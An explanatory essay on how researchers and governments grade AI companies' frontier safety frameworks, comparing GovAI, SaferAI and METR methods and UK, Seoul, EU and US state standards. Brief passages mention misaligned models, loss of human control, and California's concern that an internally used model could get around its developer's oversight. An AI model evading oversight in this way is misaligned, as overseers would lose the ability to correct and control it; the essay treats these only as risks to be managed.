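# Rubrics for grading the quality of AI safety frameworks

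## What a safety framework is and what it means to grade one

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. The main risks are help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Companies write their own frameworks under different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Outside researchers have compared the frameworks, proposed criteria for judging them, and in some cases graded them.

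Documents differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, though they admit that the figures are somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, sets it at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and instead describes harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". There is also no common standard for acceptable risk. Alaga and colleagues point out that each developer sets its own, so a company can keep every commitment in its framework even if those commitments are weak.

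### The four parts of a framework

Most frameworks have the same four components. In risk identification, the company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who would use it, for what purpose, through which steps, and which abilities the model would need. In risk assessment, the company gathers evidence about whether a given model has those abilities, mostly through tests called evaluations, and decides in advance what result counts as a warning. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards the company will apply at each level of danger, such as filters on what users can ask or security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what outsiders learn.

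A capability threshold is a level of ability at which certain safeguards become mandatory, so it ties assessment to mitigation. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In August 2026 OpenAI thought that its model Astra might reach this level. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra was its first model to do so, and stronger safeguards became mandatory.

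A stricter version of this if-then rule makes both halves measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI, asks companies to pair a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of dangerous capability, with a key control indicator, such as the share of attempts to get round a safeguard that succeed. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold. The company should also be able to explain, from its analysis of how harm would come about, why that pairing keeps the remaining risk below the most it is willing to accept.

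Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment in its original form.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a "beta" version in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, another 13 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which bound them politically, but not legally, to produce frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

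By the end of 2025, Stelling and colleagues had counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Cohere and G42, so at least four of the companies that made promises in Seoul had not published one. Meanwhile, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks, and the law now requires some developers to have some kind of framework.

### The documents in force in late 2026

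Anthropic and OpenAI each now publish two documents, one voluntary and one written to meet legal requirements, which makes grading awkward.

| Document | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Voluntary policy |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 | Compliance with California's SB 53 and other rules |
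| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's own approach, beyond legal requirements where it chooses |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Published 28 May 2026 | Compliance with California law and the EU's code of practice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 | Protocols for severe risks from its frontier models |

OpenAI's entry is the least settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra. Google DeepMind's version is the latest one listed, as of July, in the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

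The paired documents overlap but are not identical. Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Its compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, so someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy could wrongly mark the company down for having no cyber threshold. OpenAI's voluntary policy came first and remains "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026), and its legal document applies the relevant parts of that policy to particular obligations. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

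It has also become harder to tell which sentences in a framework are commitments. Since its third version, in February 2026, Anthropic's policy has contained a table with capability thresholds in one column, the company's own plans in the next, and recommendations for the whole industry in the last. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning but does not commit to following them if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the world might be less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast the field moves. A separate roadmap contains further goals, which the company describes as public targets and not hard commitments. A grader who credits the industry recommendations will give a much higher mark than one who credits only the company's own plans.

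Grades can also go out of date quickly because frameworks are revised. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite", so any grade given before version 3.0 is for a text that no longer applies.

### What a rubric is made of

A rubric is a set of qualities to be graded, called criteria, and a scale for grading them. One criterion in the GovAI rubric is credibility, which is how likely the framework is to keep risk at an acceptable level if the company follows it. The text of a framework doesn't settle this directly, so the rubric adds indicators, which are more concrete questions that help the grader judge it. One indicator for credibility is whether there are clear causal pathways from the framework's threat models, thresholds and evaluations to acceptable risk, and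 whether the assumptions behind those pathways are reasonable.

The scale turns the judgment into a mark. GovAI's scale runs from A to F, where an A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the effort clearly matches the stakes. Some rubrics also have weights, which set how much each criterion counts towards a total. For example, a framework that scored 80% on transparency and 20% on mitigation would get 50% with equal weights, but 35% if mitigation counted three times as much. Alaga and colleagues assign no weights, although they think their criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

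Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the subject. GovAI's has seven criteria and 21 indicators. The SaferAI study applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies, which makes 780 judgments. For each one, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They argue that broad criteria such as robustness are important but don't specify what a company would have to do to satisfy them. They expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader ones too. That seems plausible but isn't guaranteed, because a company could include every provision on a long list and still base its framework on a poor account of how harm would happen.

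### Text, conduct and risk

"Anthropic gets a C" could mean at least three things, depending on whether the grader judged the framework's text, the company's conduct, or the resulting level of risk.

A framework's text is the easiest thing to judge because anyone can read it. The SaferAI study grades the text. Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

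A company's conduct can fall short of its written framework in ways that outsiders can't see unless the company discloses them. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. More seriously, some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months.

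A company can also do more than its safety framework requires. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A grade based only on the policy's text would not reflect that pause.

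To judge the level of risk, a grader has to look beyond a company's promises and examine its models. Some of the material for this is now public. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that has so far gone undetected is very unlikely. Checking such claims means examining test results, monitoring and training methods, which calls for different expertise from reading a policy. The danger to the public also depends on every developer with a capable model, so the risk could be high even if one firm has an excellent framework and follows it faithfully.

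The GovAI rubric covers whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can establish either. Judging whether the company will follow it requires predicting the company's conduct, and a grader with only the published document has little evidence for that prediction.

### Why grade at all

The simplest reason Alaga and colleagues give for grading safety frameworks is that they are bound to have flaws. Nobody knows how to keep the risks from future models acceptably low with high confidence, so early frameworks will need a lot of correction. Outside graders can find errors much as peer reviewers do in science, and this helps even if a company doesn't care about its grade, as long as someone there reads the comments.

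Grading also informs the public. Few people can tell a sound framework from a merely impressive one, and companies have reason to present theirs as better than they are, a practice known as "safety washing". Grading only helps if readers know that the grade applies to the document. If a newspaper reports a high grade for a framework as a high grade for the company's safety, grading will have misled the public further.

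In 2024, GovAI argued that governments might one day require safety frameworks, and that officials would then have to judge them, either against specific rules or against a general goal of acceptable risk. GovAI thought it wise to start developing that skill early because it takes time. It also hoped that work on criteria would help the industry settle on best practices. Some governments now have such laws, which makes the need for officials who can judge frameworks much more pressing.

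The most contested reason for grading frameworks is that it might encourage competition. Companies want to look responsible, so public grades might set off a "race to the top" in which each tries to outdo the others' frameworks. Alaga and colleagues think this is most likely if people regard the grading as legitimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims to have seen this kind of competition work. He asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies almost always then took much more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in the claim, and his example concerns hiring rather than grades. But Stelling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects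 recruitment or relations with regulators.

But companies also fear holding back while their rivals do not, which is the reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. A good grade may bring a company some recruits and goodwill, which is probably enough to get it to publish a change log or name a responsible executive. Those benefits seem much less likely to outweigh the losses from delaying a major model.

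Comparing frameworks may still help where reputational pressure does not. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to detailed capability thresholds or outside auditors, its example is evidence against any competitor's claim that such a commitment is impractical or premature.

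## Listing what frameworks contain versus judging how good they are

Some studies compare frameworks without grading them. Stelling and colleagues sort earlier work into descriptive studies, which report what frameworks contain, and evaluative studies, which judge whether the contents are adequate. Two of the studies they count as descriptive, neither of which gives scores, are METR's *Common Elements* and a November 2024 issue brief on framework components by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers.

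The same sentence in a company's framework can be enough for METR to list an element as present and still score 0% from Stelling and colleagues. A list of what companies usually do can also gradually become a list of what they should do, even though listing seems safer than grading because it only reports.

### How to make an inventory

METR identifies the elements that recur across published frameworks and defines each in about a sentence. Under each element, it quotes the relevant passages by company, and a table shows which companies have the element. In the 9 December 2025 edition, METR listed nine elements across twelve frameworks.

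| Element | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in evaluations | 7 |

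Only three of the nine elements appear in every framework, so the nine are "common" in a loose sense. The rarest is full elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it not to refuse harmful requests. Some of Anthropic's early tests fell short of this.

METR's headings seem to come from the earliest frameworks. The first edition dates from August 2024, and the summary of the December 2025 edition still has a line about what "all three policies" intend, evidently left over from an earlier version. Keeping the same headings makes it easy to add new frameworks, but a list built from frameworks cannot show what all of them leave out. For example, METR has no heading for looking for risks outside the familiar categories. Stelling and colleagues, who took their criteria from risk management in other industries, found that hardly any company commits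 to doing this.

A yes-or-no mark also doesn't show how firm a commitment is. METR counts both Microsoft and NVIDIA as having conditions for halting development. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. The sentence METR quotes from NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but not what would make a pause necessary. Readers who only count names in the table will miss this difference, though the quotations show it. Anthropic's listing in the same row is out of date, since METR used version 2.2 of its policy and the company has since dropped its original commitment to pause.

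### Evaluation frequency: present, but 0%

METR defines one element of safety frameworks as "concrete timelines outlining when and how often evaluations must be performed" and finds it in nine frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues score each criterion from 0% to 100% and give those three companies 0% for evaluation frequency.

Amazon is the clearest case because both teams quote the same two sentences. Amazon says it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before it deploys new frontier models. It also promises to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. METR counts this as covering the timing of evaluations. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the commitment in their scoring note but object that Amazon doesn't specify how often it will run evaluations. They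 recommend that Amazon set both a fixed time period and a trigger based on effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

For Meta, the two teams rely on different passages. METR quotes Meta's plan to run a first set of evaluations on an early version of a model and to test further if it performs well enough. Stelling and colleagues quote a later remark that Meta "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, and they mark the company down for naming neither a time period nor an amount of compute. For OpenAI, METR quotes the rule on which deployments the Preparedness Framework covers. These include every frontier model the company plans to release externally and any significant change in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights. Stelling and colleagues list no relevant passage for OpenAI.

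All three companies tie testing to events in a model's development or release. The SaferAI criterion requires companies to repeat tests regularly, even when no such event occurs. Suppose a company tests a model, releases it in January and never updates it. By December, outsiders may have built better tools around it and found better ways to prompt it, so that it can do things it could not do in the original tests. A rule that requires testing every six months would trigger a new test even though the model had not been updated. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy accounted for such improvements by calling for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, and it scored 100%.

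OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, and it promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Stelling and colleagues give it 25% for this under a separate criterion, on how companies allow for improvements after training. So the 0% means that OpenAI has no schedule, although it recognizes the reason for having one.

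Judged by their own definitions, METR seems too generous here, and Stelling and colleagues seem slightly too harsh. METR's definition includes "how often", which "on an ongoing basis" does not specify. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, 0% means that a company does not mention the subject, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. Amazon does at least acknowledge it. Google DeepMind got 10%, and the rule that METR quotes from its framework, a further assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities, is much like Amazon's. Raising Amazon to 10% would add only about an eighth of a percentage point to its overall score.

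Despite those three zeros, the two sets of results partly agree across the twelve companies. The three companies that METR does not list under this element, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere, also score 0%. The nine that it does list score from 0% to 100%, so being listed mostly means that a company has written something about timing.

The gap is similar for accountability. METR finds it in all twelve frameworks, while the median governance score in the SaferAI study is 20%. METR has a single heading for accountability and accepts an intention to set up oversight. The SaferAI study has twenty governance criteria, covering areas such as board committees, internal audit and whether staff can safely report problems. Part of METR's evidence for Cohere is that the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final say on whether products are safe. This is a form of accountability, but it would contribute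 little to a score based on twenty criteria.

### How "common" becomes "good"

METR's *Published company policies*, a page that collects the frameworks, warns readers not to treat a listing as an endorsement. The warning is necessary because a company writing its first framework will look at what others have written and will take a list of common elements as a guide to what a respectable framework contains. California's SB 53 gives large developers another reason to use such a list. It requires them to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and few sources show what the industry agrees on better than an inventory.

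METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on METR's own list of common elements. By November 2025, METR had added SB 53 as a source. METR released the text into the public domain, so any company can copy it and fill in the gaps. METR doesn't claim that the template is good. In August 2025 it said only that the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, and by November it said that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

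A company that copied the template anyway would probably get good marks. On timing, METR's November draft calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and at various other points, such as before new teams get access to the model. It also calls for a full assessment of the company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and includes a bracketed note telling the developer to justify the trigger points. The time interval, compute trigger and justification are nearly everything that Stelling and colleagues look for on evaluation frequency. A company could therefore do well on this point in both the inventory and the graded study by using this text, even though METR doubts that it makes risks acceptable.

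The six-month interval appears in many places. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used it, explaining that the company counted in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of better elicitation. Microsoft also reassesses models at least every six months. The EU code requires updated reports on a company's most capable models at the same interval, METR's template adopts it, and Stelling and colleagues give it as their example of a suitable period. They may have chosen it independently, since six months is a round number. The repetition is not evidence that six months is short enough, though a newcomer who saw the figure in five places could easily assume that somebody had checked.

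### What each method is good for

An inventory is useful to someone who needs wording or wants to see the range of practice, such as a company drafting a policy or an official drafting a rule. It is also quick to check, because the reader can see from the quotation whether the element is there. The elements it marks as missing are probably more informative than those it marks as present, since a company that has written nothing on a subject has not made even a weak commitment on it.

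A graded study is better for telling strong commitments from weak ones and for showing a company what to change, as the note on Amazon does. But it leaves more room for dispute and takes far more work. Stelling and colleagues reviewed over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions.

Even so, Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a framework describes the right processes, not whether those processes are well designed, so their scores are not quite judgments of quality. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment. It could also get credit for outside auditors who lack the expertise or independence to be useful. On evaluation frequency, Anthropic got 100% with an interval of six months, while Naver got 90% for a goal of testing every three months,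 or sooner if performance rises sixfold. The marks reflect how fully each company specified its rule, not which rule is safer. In that respect, the SaferAI study is a much more detailed inventory, with extra credit for specific and firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues say that to judge the processes themselves, a grader would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

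That lack of evidence is a good reason not to grade frameworks. Another is that the field has few settled standards to grade them against. On how new those standards are, Stelling and colleagues cite *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson. Alaga and colleagues, and Titus in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed criteria in 2024 but did not apply them.

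Relationships with companies may matter too, though this is a guess about motives. The Frontier Model Forum would largely be grading its own members. METR offers to help companies that are considering a framework, and in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses. A public ranking could put that access at risk. But METR is willing to judge companies when it has more to go on than a policy document, as it has done in published reviews of particular Anthropic risk reports. Graders can have ties to companies as well. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then graded it.

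## Using government guidance and law as the standard

A grader who finds no settled standard in the field can use a government's. Since October 2023, governments have set out what a safety framework should contain, first in guidance, then in promises for companies to sign, and later in law. Researchers began grading companies against the guidance within days of its release, although the government that issued it had presented it as a list of options.

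### The UK's list of practices

The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The document covers nine areas, from securing model weights to labelling AI-generated material. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", is the closest to a modern safety framework and has seven practices. A company should assess risks before it develops or deploys a model, set risk thresholds in advance, and commit to particular mitigations at each threshold. It should also fit the mitigations to the stage of deployment, prepare to pause if the mitigations are not in place, share details with governments and other companies, and set up internal accountability with outside verification.

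The guidance says thresholds should be defined by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It acknowledges that the science of evaluation was too immature for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, so it suggests deliberately cautious "buffer" thresholds. It also says that companies may consider expert forecasts and unexpected results from exploratory testing.

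The government wrote that the document was not "government policy that must be enacted" and that some of its measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. But it also wanted to help readers of company policies understand "what good policy might look like", which is close to inviting them to grade those policies. Leading companies published their safety policies on the same day, at the government's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

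### Six companies and 42 practices

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded these statements before the summit, in a review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen people, including safety researchers, forecasters and experts on regulation, scored six companies on the 42 practices in the guidance. A company got 2 points if its statement met a practice, 1 if it "maybe" did, and 0 if it did not. At least two people checked each score. The team converted each company's total, out of 84, into a percentage and a letter grade, and published the spreadsheet so readers could try different scores.

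| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling, with a policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling, where it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling, with a policy still in preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
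| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and preventing misuse |

No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the team suspected was too vague.

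Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues conclude that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. This is slightly imprecise because the percentage is a share of points, and a company that "maybe" met every practice would get 50%. A bigger problem is that all 42 practices count equally. Responsible capability scaling accounts for only 14 of the 84 points, so a company that had no plan for more dangerous models but met every other practice could get 83% and outscore Anthropic. Equal weights don't suit a reader who mainly wants to know about catastrophic risk, though they may suit guidance that also covers bias and fraud.

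The scores also depend on how well each company answered. Anthropic lost points on training data because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. A better answer would have raised its grade even if its practices had stayed the same. The companies may also not have known exactly what graders would look for. The government had asked them about nine broad areas, and it published the detailed practices on the same day as their replies, though some companies may have seen drafts.

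MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, was much harsher in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It thought most of the government's requests were fine but criticized the list for leaving out independent risk assessments, and it considered none of the companies' policies close to adequate. Anthropic's 82% doesn't contradict this, since it measures only how well the company's statement matched the list.

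### One company and seven practices

In *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) used the same guidance to examine one company in more depth, but gave no scores. They counted 27 concrete recommendations in the part on capability scaling. Four researchers each chose the six they thought essential, meaning that a responsible scaling policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. Eight recommendations were each chosen by at least two researchers, and the team merged two on thresholds to leave seven. They then compared Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 with those seven.

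The team praised Anthropic for combining forecasts of future abilities with tests of present ones, and for preparing to pause. It also liked the rule that, for the most dangerous models, Anthropic would need positive evidence of safety as well as tests that found no danger.

Its main criticism was that the thresholds in Anthropic's policy were vague. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. A model would reach ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. A tentative threshold for ASL-4 was that AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold, which the guidance was meant to prevent. The ASL-4 threshold could also shift as other risks changed. If advances in biotechnology raised the annual risk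 of a biological attack without AI to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before ASL-4 safeguards applied.

Anthropic's policy mentioned talking to governments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, the talks would be about loosening Anthropic's own restrictions. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted companies to alert governments whenever a model crossed a set threshold, and outsiders to check individual test results from ASL-3 onwards, earlier than Anthropic planned.

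Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had said that Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling, so the closer reading found gaps in the company's strongest area. The two findings are compatible because the earlier review mostly gave Anthropic credit for having a policy when the other companies did not, while the later one assessed whether the policy was specific enough to work.

The UK guidance calls for companies to set testable thresholds but doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so anyone who grades against it has to get that number elsewhere. Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked to other industries, where the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. They estimated that Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold implied a biological catastrophe about once a century, 100 times as often as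 the most tolerant of those limits allows.

### The Seoul commitments as a checklist

In May 2024, companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gave graders a list of the companies' own promises. The document has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|
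| Identify, assess and manage risks (paragraphs I–V) | Assess risks throughout a model's life; set thresholds for intolerable risk; explain how mitigations will keep risk within them; say what happens if a model crosses one; keep improving at all of this |
| Be accountable (VI) | Maintain internal governance with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Be transparent (VII–VIII) | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments; share more with trusted bodies, such as its home government; explain how outsiders help to judge its risks, its framework and its adherence |

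Some items are much harder to satisfy than others. A company must explain how it chose its risk thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below a threshold. But the item on outside involvement only requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company could fully satisfy it by writing that they don't.

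A grader would also have to decide how to treat changes to a company's policy. Anthropic has dropped its original pledge to pause, which looks like a breach of the commitment not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. But the commitments also let a company's approach "evolve" if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. The text supports grading this as either a broken promise or a permitted update, depending on how strict the grader is.

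### What the law asks a framework to contain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage "systemic" risks, its term for very large-scale harms. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The experts who drafted its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. The chapter asks for a framework that contains:

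- the points at which the company will run lighter tests between full assessments, and why it chose them
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and why they are sound
- the mitigations it would need at each level, or "tier", of risk
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed
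- who is responsible for what, and how it will update the framework

METR's list of common elements includes nothing like the timing estimates. A grader could use them to see whether a company expects to need its next set of safeguards in three months or three years. The company must also review its framework at least once a year, checking whether it is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the EU, gets an unredacted copy.

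California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a company to publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Most are familiar, including thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased model weights, third-party assessment and internal governance. A less common one is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

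New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators amended the act in March 2026 and copied its framework requirements from California. The amended act no longer bans deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An earlier text from the New York State Senate required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether a developer had followed its own rules. That would have made a good grading criterion, but California's requirements have no equivalent.

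Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that July by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### How the texts treat thresholds

All of these texts ask about thresholds, but they don't ask for the same thing.

| Text | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, 2023 | Specific, testable observations, so that informed observers would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold | No |
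| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons, examples and some way to assess whether a model has crossed them | Politically |
| EU Code, 2025 | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached, with a safety margin and reasons for thinking that they keep risk acceptable | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A description of how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses | Yes |

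The grade for Anthropic's 2023 ASL-3 threshold, a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, depends heavily on which text is used as the standard. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found the threshold too vague to verify, so it falls short of the UK guidance. Under the Seoul commitments, Anthropic would also have to explain why it chose this threshold and give examples. Under the EU Code, it would have to make the threshold measurable. In California, the same threshold would probably be enough if Anthropic also described how it decided what was significant. California's law, which has the most direct force, therefore sets the lowest standard for thresholds and requires much less precision than the voluntary UK guidance.

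None of the texts specifies how much risk a company may accept. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires a company to justify its risk tiers and to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. But the company chooses the tiers, and it may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

### Comparing companies with the EU Code

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight companies with parts of the EU Code. Its table lists measures from the Code beside each company's statements on decisions, advice, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. The institute found no public framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It found no mention of internal or external audit in the frameworks of Meta and xAI, and no oversight body in xAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI addressed every topic in the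 table, though OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to board oversight.

The table contains no scores, but the news site DIGIT reported that a wider review, apparently by the same institute, found every company well below emerging standards such as the Code. It listed measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for mitigations among the basics that companies still failed to meet.

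Several of the measures in the table are duties of the company, and the Code doesn't require the framework to describe them in detail. For example, the Code calls for companies to give someone the job of checking their risk processes, and a company could do this without mentioning it in its framework. Some of the entries for Google DeepMind come from version 2.0 of its framework, although the column is for version 3.0. A low mark against the Code doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, companies are free to comply with the AI Act in other ways.

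METR made a looser comparison in December 2025 by adding relevant passages from the EU Code and SB 53 to its inventory. It did not judge whether any company's wording satisfies them.

### Whether official texts make good standards

The main appeal of an official text is its legitimacy. A company can't dismiss a promise it signed or a law it must obey as easily as it can dismiss a think tank's criteria. Official texts also give graders shared definitions. For example, California and New York now both define catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

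But companies helped shape the texts that graders use to judge them. The UK government consulted companies as well as academics and civil society, and six of the nine areas in its guidance repeat commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023. Anthropic had published its policy five weeks before the guidance came out. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the government had taken up the idea. Anthropic had the earliest such policy, so it isn't surprising that it came top in a test that rewarded having one. Still, the government went beyond what companies were already doing, since its list included practices that none of the six companies met.

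In *Figuring on Biggering*, the science policy scholar Stilgoe raised the more basic objection that responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of risk. If that is right, a high score against the UK guidance is weak evidence of safety, however carefully the graders work.

Some of the people who write official standards also write rubrics. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the GovAI rubric, is one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs listed on the cover of the EU chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The overlap probably improves both documents, because few people know the subject well. But it also means that when the rubric and the Code agree on a point, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

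A legal standard also tends to be a minimum. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the EU chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". A minimum helps identify companies that fall short but is of little use for ranking the rest. If every large developer complies with SB 53, they will all get full marks on a rubric based only on whether a framework covers the ten subjects.

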